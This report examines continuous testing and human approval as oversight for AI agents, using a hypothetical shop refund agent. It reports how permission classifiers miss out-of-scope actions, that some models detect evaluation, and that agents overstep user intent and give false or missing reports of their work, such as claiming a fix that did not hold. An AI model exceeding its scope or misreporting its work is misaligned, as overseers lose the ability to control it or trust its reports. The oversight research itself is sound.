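# Continuous testing of AI agents in operation as a form of human oversight

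## What continuous testing is, and where direct supervision falls short

Continuous testing of an AI agent means checking whether it does its job correctly for as long as it does that job, not only before it starts. It is a form of human oversight, which is how people find out what an automated system is doing, correct it and stop it. Traditionally, a person watches the system and approves its actions. This is difficult with agents because they act faster than people can read, so it matters how much of this supervision tests could replace.

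In this report, an AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, acting through software tools such as a database or a payment service. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, notes that there is no consensus definition. It describes agents by their common features, which are some independent planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps towards a goal that a user has set. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) defines an agent as a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the "harness" (the prompts, memory, tool definitions, permissions and retry rules around the model), E the environment in which it acts, and U the person or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing the tools or the feedback can change the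 agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same, so a test result applies to the whole configuration.

Direct supervision means a person watches or approves the agent's actions before or as they take effect. On IMDA's scale, a person may review every action, approve the agent's actions at significant steps, or approve them only at critical steps or failures. At the far end of the scale, the agent needs no approval and people at most audit its actions afterwards, which is not direct supervision as defined here.

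In-production testing means testing an agent while it does real work.

### Testing and watching

People often use "monitoring" for both testing and watching. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any type of measurement after a system is at least partly in operation, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. That definition suits a survey of a whole field, but it is too broad for deciding what can substitute for a supervisor, because testing and watching yield very different knowledge.

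Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles 10,000 refund requests a day. For each one, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the request against the shop's refund rules, and either pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the request to a member of staff.

Passive monitoring of this agent would mean recording every request, payment, response time and complaint. Suppose the average refund rises by a fifth in one week. The shop would know that something had changed but not whether the change was bad, because the log contains no correct answers to compare the refunds with. A supplier may have shipped a batch of broken kettles, or the agent may have started paying people with no claim.

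A test comes with a right answer, or with a way to get one. The shop's staff could write an artificial request to return an item on day 45, when the rules allow 30 days, and slip it in among the real requests. The agent should refuse, so if it gives a refund, the staff can see that it failed without having to interpret a chart. An artificial task of this kind, with a known right outcome, is a planted case. The staff could also test the agent on real requests, where the right outcomes aren't known beforehand. They would draw 100 of yesterday's requests at random, work out from the rules what should have happened in each, and compare that with what the agent did. This is a graded sample.

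Both methods aim to estimate the failure rate, the share of cases in which the agent does something it should not or fails to do something it should. Grading also depends on watching, because nobody can grade yesterday's refunds without a record of them. But even a detailed record does not give the failure rate unless someone checks it against a standard.

### Why tests before release leave gaps

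Developers already test agents in safety before release, and Rao and colleagues call such tests common and valuable. The obvious alternative to continuous testing is to rely on these tests alone, but they leave things out.

An agent's appeal is that nobody has to spell out the steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that if a system is flexible by design, nobody can list all its possible sequences of actions, or all its failures, in advance. They think reliable coverage is out of reach for most organisations that use agents, because thoroughly testing multi-step behaviour costs far more than testing single answers. The shop can write test requests about late returns and missing receipts, but it won't think of the customer who returns half of a gift set, bought with a voucher, on behalf of a dead relative.

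An agent can also respond differently to the same request on different days. Zhu and Cai illustrate this with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline service in which the scoring program checks the final state of the database against the company's policies. This setting is very close to the refund agent's. Agents succeeded on every one of several attempts much less often than on a single attempt. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, and errors are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. An agent that gets a certain kind of request right nine times in ten will get it right eight times in a row with probability 0.9^8, or about 43%. A single pass before release is therefore weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails one time in ten will usually pass too.

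The agent's surroundings also change. Practitioners at the workshops that informed Rao and colleagues' publication said it was difficult to keep up with vendors who release new versions quickly and add features to systems already in use. For the shop, the model's supplier may ship an update, the refund rules may change for the holidays, and customers may tell each other which wording gets a refund. A test that the agent passed in March is evidence only about the version in use then, under the rules that applied at the time.

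Rao and colleagues also mention that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently when they are not. Test recognition, the ability to tell a test from real work, is also a problem for planted cases, since those are tests too. Planted cases also share the open-endedness problem, because somebody has to think of them. Graded samples handle that problem better, because a request like the unusual gift-set one will eventually turn up in the sample, provided such requests aren't too rare.

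Rao and colleagues conclude from these gaps that testing must continue after release. Mitchell and colleagues start from much the same gaps and infer that somebody must assess the agent's actions in real time, which they see as a reason to build human supervision more deeply into the process. The two conclusions are compatible, but the costs of acting on them differ enormously.

### What it would take to check everything

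Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to check a refund request carefully, which means opening the order, reading the message, applying the rules, and approving or rejecting the request. Checking 10,000 requests a day would take 30,000 minutes, or 500 hours. That is 62.5 eight-hour shifts without breaks, so the shop needs 63 reviewers each day. Each reviewer gets through 160 requests a shift. If requests arrive seven days a week and staff work five, the shop needs to employ 88 reviewers.

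A clerk with no agent might settle a simple refund in about the same three minutes, so the shop might question whether the agent is useful. Zhu and Cai make the general point that a requirement to confirm every action can eliminate the value of delegating.

The shop may then be tempted to keep the approval step but hire fewer people. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day would have just under 29 seconds per request, though the shop could still truthfully say that a person approves every refund.

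### What supervision does to supervisors

Even a shop that paid for all 63 might not get the oversight it paid for. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that overseeing an automated system erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on decades of research about automation and on newer studies of generative AI.

Approval fatigue is the first effect to appear. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission and the answer is nearly always yes, people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a trial in which testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

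Fatigue combines with automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes this bias as over-trust in an automated system that has performed reliably in the past, so a good record makes the bias worse. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A review screen that opens with "Refund $40: approve?" has this effect.

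Meanwhile, the supervisor loses situation awareness, the grasp of what is going on and what it means. Someone who clicks through an agent's finished refund decisions may not notice a problem with kettles this week that someone handling refunds all day would know about. The supervisor also loses skill, though more slowly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on "deskilling" and "intuition rust" among people who rely on AI over long periods. They worry most about newcomers, who may never acquire the expertise they are supposed to apply when the machine fails.

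Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the current situation, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. If the refund agent gets 1 in 200 requests wrong, a reviewer who handles 160 requests a shift sees an error a little less than once a shift. If the agent improves to 1 in 2,000, the reviewer sees an error about once every twelve shifts, with some 2,000 correct decisions to approve in between.

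Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse over time. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads fluently, training can favour confident summaries that are easy to skim but uninformative. The shop can have a similar problem even if it doesn't train anything. A 99% approval rate could come from a very good agent or from a reviewer who has stopped reading, and the shop can't tell which from the approvals alone.

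Fatigue and the biases have long been observed in other fields, and they very likely affect people who supervise agents too. The evidence for lasting mental decline is weaker. Some of it is self-reported, and the brain measurements that Mitchell and colleagues cite come from people writing essays with a language model, a task quite different from checking refunds. They call that evidence initial. They are also mainly concerned with users who supervise an agent while pursuing a goal of their own. The shop's reviewers have only one job, so their attention isn't divided in this way, but their work is still repetitive.

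### How developers oversee their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines how people supervise agents when they have to work out how to do it themselves. In July and August 2025, the researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each. All of them used software agents at work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. The interviewer let participants explain what oversight meant to them instead of giving them a definition, and the researchers sorted the transcripts into themes.

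Four kinds of work emerged: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with the agent, watching it as it runs, and reviewing the result. Watching the agent run most resembles direct supervision, and it hardly happened. Most participants never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because participants had split their tasks into small pieces that finished quickly. When someone did catch a problem midway, correcting the agent didn't reliably help. One developer found that the agent would not get back on track and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

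So the developers relied mainly on reviewing the work afterwards, and they took shortcuts when they did. They read the agent's plan instead of the code, treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything that looked wrong. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know, where they had reason to be more cautious. One participant, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and took their agreement as a good sign.

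One participant, however, read and approved every line, reasoning that other people's decisions depended on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can inspect, rather than as laziness.

This is a small study, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. It includes no count of the errors that the shortcuts let through, so it can show that experienced people supervise this way but not how much harm results. It also isn't independent of the argument in the previous section, because Samir Passi co-wrote both papers and Mitchell and colleagues cite the interviews as evidence. Still, nearly all of the participants had given up on watching, even though they were experts with generous resources and their material was unusually easy to inspect.

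One developer went further than the others interviewed and made a case for replacing supervision with testing. If people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted, the developer said, nobody would need to look at the code at all. Humans would review the tests, take full responsibility for them, and treat everything else as a black box. Most of the difficulty lies in guaranteeing that the tests are complete.

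### Repairing supervision or moving away from it

Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep the job of supervision, and they want developers and employers to redesign it around the person who does it, giving that person's needs the same priority as the agent's abilities. Much of their paper lists ways to do this. In the shop, a reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's. Related requests might arrive in a batch so that the reviewer can judge them together. Reviewers would take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly handle refunds without an agent to keep up their skill. Nobody would approve a request they stood to gain from.

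Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. That seems right, but a harder problem is that several of their remedies work by slowing the reviewer down. If recording a decision first adds one minute per refund, the shop needs 84 people a day instead of 63. The remedies are also mostly proposals, many of them borrowed from other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues call for studies of whether these measures work with agents.

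The opposing view is that having people approve each action does not work at high volume. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He compares them to nurses who answer every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real emergency. A Google Cloud executive in the same article describes a move in security work towards "an AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans". IMDA, which does not sell agents, also considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale.

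Amazon and Google have an interest in customers running many agents with few people, and Brandwine offers experience and an analogy but no measurements. Still, Brandwine and Mitchell agree almost completely on the facts about human attention. Mitchell and colleagues do not argue that a person should approve every action. Their inventory includes limits within which the agent may act alone, so that people can focus on decisions that need judgement. It also includes planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices, and setting the agent tasks with a known correct response to see whether it responds correctly. The two sides disagree about whether an attentive person, present while the agent acts, remains the main safeguard.

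Brandwine's substitute is "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, the logs record on whose behalf it acted, and whoever deployed it is responsible for the damage. This establishes who is to blame for a bad refund but doesn't detect it. The owner of an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day can be fully accountable and still not know that it began refunding late returns on Tuesday. A test can reveal this.

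A test can do only some of a supervisor's work, though. The person supervising the refund agent learns how often it is wrong, notices when it gets worse, stops a particular payment before it goes out, settles the odd request that the rules don't cover, and can explain the decision to an angry customer. If the agent fails a planted case at ten in the morning, that is good evidence that something has gone wrong with late returns, but it doesn't recover the money paid out at nine.

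## Deciding which actions still need a person's approval

Approval makes sense for actions where one mistake does serious harm, because it can stop a single payment. Testing can only limit how long a fault lasts, so it suits actions where each mistake is small and the danger is that they add up. Most agents take actions of both kinds, so the shop has to decide for each action whether to require approval.

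### Sorting the actions

The shop first lists everything the agent can do through its tools, including things nobody expects it to do. If the payment tool accepts any amount, then "pay $50,000" belongs on the list. For each action, the shop asks whether it can undo a mistake, how much a single mistake could cost at worst, how often the agent takes the action, and how soon someone would notice a mistake without looking for it.

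| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Worst loss from one mistake | Frequency | When an error shows | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a request to staff | Yes | A few minutes of staff time | 500 a day | Same day | Test |
| Refuse a refund | Yes, by paying later | A lost customer | 2,500 a day | Within days, if the customer complains | Test |
| Pay up to $200 | Rarely | $200 | 6,980 a day | Perhaps never | Test |
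| Pay more than $200 | Rarely | $5,000 | 20 a day | Perhaps never | One person approves |
| Refund every buyer of a recalled product | No | $200,000 | Twice a month | Within days | Two people approve |
| Change the refund rules | Yes, but not the payments already made | No clear limit | Never needed | Unknown | Agent has no access |

Customers will complain when the agent wrongly refuses them, but they have no reason to when it wrongly pays them, so overpayments stay hidden until somebody checks.

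Small refunds are harder to decide on because the shop can rarely get the money back. IMDA lists making payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, along with permanently deleting data. Applied strictly, that would require a reviewer to approve every $50 refund, and the shop would again need 63 reviewers. But IMDA also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. That suits the shop better, because it can tolerate an irreversible action if the most it can lose is $200.

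The more formal rule for software security in Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) has the same difficulty. It uses five criteria: how bad a mistake would be, whether it is reversible, whether the decision must be made faster than a competent person could review it, whether something independent of the agent can check the result, and whether an adversary can shape the agent's inputs. Ghanem ranks reversibility first, because it "converts an error into a cost". Applied literally, the rule sends small refunds to a human approver, since they are hard to reverse and there is time to review each one. Frequency isn't a criterion and appears only in the discussion of trade-offs, where Ghanem accepts more autonomy if the volume would turn review into rubber-stamping. For the refund agent, frequency is the deciding factor, so it should be a criterion from the start.

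The shop can also move an action to a different row. If it waits overnight before sending refunds, it can undo any of them until morning. If it builds the $200 limit into the payment tool, the agent can't exceed the limit even if it reasons badly. Ghanem calls a set of limits like this an action envelope. An accountable person fixes it in advance, the agent acts freely inside it, and people audit a sample afterwards. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, that works this way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action the director hasn't authorised.

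Some actions should be off limits to an agent, even with approval or testing. Dayos, a business software company described in IMDA's framework, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, with regular audits of a selection. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is a workable way to sort requests, but IMDA gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether Dayos put each type in the right category.

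### What a fault costs before anyone notices

For frequent actions, the shop can estimate what it risks by relying on tests:

loss before detection = cases per day × added failure rate × cost per failure × detection delay in days

The detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and when someone responsible learns of it. Calculating it is part of alarm design, so we assume a delay of three days here.

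Suppose the refund agent normally gets 0.5% of requests wrong, and an update raises this to 2%. The added failure rate is 1.5 percentage points, or 150 more bad refunds a day. At $50 each, they cost the shop $7,500 a day, or $22,500 over three days.

Having people review every request takes 500 hours a day, which costs $15,000 at $30 an hour. Over the same three days that is $45,000, and the shop also pays for review on all the days when there is no fault. Full review would lose money even if the fault never ended and reviewers caught every bad refund, because at a 2% failure rate the agent makes 200 bad refunds a day, worth $10,000 in total.

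The same comparison works for a single action. Approval pays for itself when

failure rate × cost per failure × share of failures the reviewer catches > cost of one review

A three-minute review costs $1.50. If each failure costs $50 and the reviewer catches every error, requiring approval saves money only when the agent gets more than 3% of requests wrong. If the reviewer catches half the errors, the threshold is 6%. Checking 100 of the day's requests afterwards takes five hours and costs $150.

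The formula counts only the added failures, not the ordinary 50 bad refunds a day, worth $2,500, that continue whether or not the shop tests. It assumes that the failure rate stays at 2%. If customers find wording that gets them a bad refund and share it online, each day of delay will cost more than the one before. The formula also omits the goodwill lost through wrongful refusals, which is hard to price.

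Ghanem hypothesizes that at high volume, auditing a sample catches more than requiring approval for every action. While the fault lasts, a tired reviewer who notices one bad refund in ten still stops 20 of the day's 200, whereas a sample of 100 would contain about two, both already paid. Auditing does better only if it leads someone to end the fault. Ghanem reports no experiment on this, but says the hypothesis fails if people who approve every action keep up their catch rate as volume rises.

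### When one failure is the whole loss

When a manufacturer recalls a product, the agent can refund every buyer at once. It does this 24 times a year, and a typical batch is 4,000 orders at $50 each, or $200,000 in total. If it picks the wrong product, the shop pays 4,000 people who were owed nothing.

With the same rise in the failure rate and the same three-day delay, the loss formula gives an average loss of about $590, but any one shop will lose either nothing or $200,000. Cutting the detection delay to a minute wouldn't help, because the first failure causes the entire loss. The agent's record wouldn't give much warning either, because at a failure rate of 2%, the first wrong batch would take about two years on average to appear.

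By comparison, approval costs only $60, which pays two people to spend an hour each checking the product code and the list of buyers. Even at the ordinary failure rate of 0.5%, the expected loss per batch is $1,000, so the check pays for itself if they catch one in every sixteen wrong batches.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, reach a similar conclusion from banking. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan from the probability of default, the share they lose if the borrower defaults, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee replace these with the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", or how far the harm reaches. They prove that when the harm is irreversible, no amount of detection can make up for a lack of prevention. The proof assumes that review cannot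 intercept the irreversible action. That is true of a test after the fact and of an approver who has stopped reading, but not of an approver who reads the batch before it goes out. The result is therefore a strong argument against relying on tests for recalls, and a reason to prefer hard limits to approval where the shop can set them.

An approval step provides little oversight if people approve everything without scrutiny. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades agents by how much they do alone. Even if an agent's settings require human approval, the paper credits the agent with it only if the logs show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them.

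People may also pay closer attention to decisions they rarely have to make. In its August 2026 announcement about its coding agent, Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of requests to run a particular command but 39% of the agent's plans. Some of that gap must exist because plans are easier to disagree with, and a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, users who approve nearly all requests to run commands evidently do read some of what the agent shows them.

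### From approval to testing in stages

A new refund agent has no track record to justify skipping approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that developers should relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. The usual method is staged release, which gives the agent a growing share of the work as long as its results remain good.

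Testing starts with a shadow run, in which the agent works on real inputs but its actions have no effect. The shop's clerks go on deciding refunds while the agent records what it would have done. When a clerk and the agent disagree, another person works out the right answer without knowing who made which decision, because the clerk may be wrong. That person should also check some of the cases where they agree, since both can make the same mistake. The shop might compare 2,000 requests and let the agent proceed if it gets no more than 10 wrong (0.5%) and never tries to pay beyond its limits. The shop has to set the threshold, because a tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does.

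A shadow run doesn't show what happens when the agent's actions take effect, such as a customer disputing a message or the payment service timing out halfway through a payment. So the agent next handles a small share of real requests, say 5%, and a person approves each decision before it takes effect. Reviewing 500 requests a day takes 25 hours and costs $750. After two weeks, or 7,000 requests, the agent can move on if reviewers had to correct no more than 35 of them and someone else, regrading a sample, finds that the reviewers caught the errors.

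After that the shop stops approving small refunds one by one. It raises the agent's share to 20%, then 50%, then 100%, and grades a random sample each day. Raising the share in steps limits losses, since by the loss formula the same fault costs $1,500 a day at 20% and $7,500 at 100%. The agent should stay at each step long enough for slow errors to surface, which for refunds may mean waiting for the month's accounts. A person still approves refunds above $200 and all recalls.

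The shop also needs to decide in advance when to restrict the agent again. For example, if the failure rate in the sample rises above 1%, the agent goes back to handling a 5% share with full review. A single payment above the limit should stop the agent until someone has found out how the limit failed. A new model, new tools or new refund rules should require another shadow run.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends much of this to its customers. *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* describes mature teams that run a shadow test beside the live system for every significant release and automatically return to the previous version when sampled live interactions score low. In these teams, both business owners and engineers approve any change that increases the agent's autonomy. AWS also warns that a team that hasn't rehearsed the return procedure may discover missing permissions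 or mismatched versions during an incident.

An organisation can expand a release by adding users, systems and tools, as well as by increasing its share of traffic. IMDA describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase it built central logging and worked out which outside tools to trust. It is now extending access to other agencies, and will later include contractors. These early restrictions limit the damage each failure can do, whereas a small share of traffic limits the number of cases.

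### How Claude Code handed approval to a classifier

Developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have already handed much of their approval work to another model rather than to testing. Their case still shows how to measure such a handover.

Claude Code originally asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the August announcement gives 97%. Auto mode, introduced in 2026, replaces most of the requests with a classifier. The classifier is a judge model (a language model that grades or flags another model's work) that can also block an action before it happens.

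Edits to files inside the project and actions that only read data skip the classifier. It puts every other action through a quick first check that errs towards blocking, then uses a slower second check to reason about whatever the first one flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the person.

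Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it missed 5.7%. The first check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52, but it would also have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

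Whether 17% is acceptable depends on how well people do. In the trial where testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also found that testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This supports the half of Ghanem's hypothesis that approval gets worse with volume. The trial didn't test the other half, because nobody audited a sample for comparison. The testers were paid to work on code that wasn't theirs, so developers working on their own projects may do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results.

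Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits weren't, such as cleaning up old files without saying whose. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the intended limits. Over a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing project files. Ji and colleagues point out that these tasks differ from ordinary use, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. A miss rate depends on both the classifier and the cases used to test it, so the shop can't assume that either figure applies to refunds.

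*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines why classifiers fail, using the same 128 tasks. The researchers recorded what three products' agents tried to do and what each product's classifier decided. The classifiers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. Stronger models didn't reliably help. The problem was that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared nowhere in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope and submitted the same actions again, the classifiers missed 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and wrongly blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents redid the tasks with that sentence included, they attempted no out-of-scope actions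 in 384 runs.

Yang and colleagues wrote those sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, which a shop's own rules seldom are. Still, before the shop lets anything other than a person approve refunds, it should write down what the agent may refund, to whom and up to what amount. Where it can, it should enforce these limits in software instead of relying on a model's judgement. In one run, even with the scope stated, Codex's classifier approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually with a note that the damage would be small or reversible.

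Other companies also report fewer interruptions. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, says that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures measure convenience, and a classifier that approved everything would score better on both.

Even keen users still approve some actions themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog. One goes back to checking each step by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Another has instructed auto mode never to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The shop should write down which actions need a person's approval, following roughly the same division that these engineers make by habit.

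### What experienced users do instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how supervision changes with experience, before auto mode became the default. Among people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between a user's messages.)

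Anthropic reads this as a change of method. It suggests that newcomers seldom need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but less reassuring explanations also fit the data. As Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected the agent, and another 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study also doesn't count errors that nobody interrupted, so it can't show that stepping in catches as many errors as checking each action beforehand.

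Anthropic found that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either turned them off this way or told the agent to stop asking before it ran commands. People abandon frequent approval whether or not anything has replaced it. An organization that plans the replacement can at least choose which approvals to keep.

The study also gives a rough idea of how many actions should need approval. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If people approved only those, they would have less than a hundredth of the work of approving every action. But a model made these classifications from limited context, and about half the actions were in software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is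 sending an email to a customer, which a refund agent does all day. For such an agent, the choice of which actions need approval has to depend more on the worst loss an action could cause than on whether it can be undone.

Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. Some laws do require a person to be involved, regardless of the arithmetic. Where the shop is free to choose, the arithmetic justifies requiring approval for the 20 large refunds a day, which takes about an hour's work, and for two recalls a month.

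## Recording what the agent does

Unlike someone who approves a refund as the request comes in, someone who checks it the next day can see only what the shop kept. The shop therefore needs a run record for every request before it can rely on testing. A run record is the full log of one task, from the customer's message to any resulting payment. It is good enough if a grader who has never seen the case can use it to work out both what the agent should have done and what it did.

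### One refund's record

Suppose a customer receives a $40 kettle on 2 May and asks for a refund on 20 May because it leaks. The rules allow 30 days, so the agent should refund $40, once. The record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Contents for this request |
|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message and a photo, received 20 May at 10:02 |
| Instructions | Prompt version 14, refund rules version 9 |
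| Model | The model the shop requested and the exact version that answered |
| First tool call | Look up order 88213. Result: kettle, $40, delivered 2 May |
| Second tool call | Refund $40 on order 88213. Result: no reply after 30 seconds |
| Third tool call | Refund $40 on order 88213. Result: paid, payment number 702 |
| Approval | None required up to $200 |
| Agent's report | "Refunded $40 for a faulty kettle." |
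| Payment ledger, an hour later | Two payments of $40 on order 88213, numbers 701 and 702 |

The customer got $80. The payment service had carried out the first refund, but its reply got lost, so the agent tried again. The report is accurate as far as the agent could tell, and a grader who read nothing else would mark the case correct. The missing reply is a reason for suspicion, but it takes the ledger to settle the matter. Even then, the shop has to search by order number, because a search for payment 702 would find one correct refund. (The shop can prevent this particular fault by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment service ignore repeats.)

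The record needs the version of the rules and the order details as the agent saw them, because both may have changed by the time someone grades the case. It needs two entries for the model because a supplier can change which model a name refers to. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for software logs, has separate fields for the model requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that answered, such as "gpt-4-0613".

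For a refund above $200, the record would also include who approved it, what they saw, how long they took and whether they changed anything. A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, includes the version of the policy that authorised each tool call. If the shop finds a mistake in version 9 of its rules, it can use a field like this to identify every payment made under that version.

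### Why the agent's own report isn't enough

Agents sometimes give a false account of their work or none at all. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) examined 739 runs in which an agent had damaged a database. In 149 of them (20%), the agent left no usable account of the damage. Of these, 123 ended without any report, nearly always because the agent had reached its turn limit. Agents wrote reports in the remaining 616 of the 739 runs, and at least 26 of those reports (4.2%) missed or denied the damaging change. Missing reports were therefore a bigger problem than false ones, and an organization that checks only finished reports would overlook the runs that have none.

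When coding agents do misreport, they mostly exaggerate their success. This accounted for 69% of the unfaithful claims in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong place, so the person who asked for them didn't get them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of agents' failures and found 679 cases (10.3%) in which the agent had misrepresented its own actions. Both percentages are shares of things that went wrong, so the shop can't use them to estimate how often to expect a false report.

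An agent can also check its work and still be wrong. In an experiment in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an agent had to repair a database fault that an outside process re-created about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after running a test that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. Checks of the database itself caught all 11 false reports. On the normal version of the task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

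The shop could make the same mistake by reading the ledger too early, since a bank may reject a payment the day after the payment service accepts it. The shop should read the ledger soon after each run and again once payments have settled.

Software can make this comparison for every refund. Each payment in the ledger should match exactly one run record, for the same amount, and each payment in a run record should appear in the ledger. This catches duplicate refunds, refunds that never arrived and payments with no record. It doesn't catch refunds that the rules forbid, because the ledger and the record will still match, so finding those requires grading.

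### Where to put the recorder

The shop can record inside the agent, in the software that runs the model. It can also record at the tool layer, where a gateway passes the agent's calls to the order database and the payment service.

A recorder inside the agent captures the prompt, the model's intermediate text and the reasons it gave, which help explain a failure. But a bug in the agent's software can also disable this recorder. A recorder at the tool layer captures what reached the payment service, regardless of what the agent reported. It doesn't capture the agent's reasons, though, and it misses any action that doesn't pass through the gateway, just as Claude Code's classifier misses edits to project files.

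The shop should keep both logs and put the same run number on them. It can then use the tool-layer log as evidence of what happened and the agent's log to find out why. AINews reports that a monitor OpenAI built for its own agents reads the entire session, including the model's reasoning. That makes sense for spotting bad intentions, but the shop should use the tool-layer log to check whether a customer was paid, because the reasoning is only the agent's own account.

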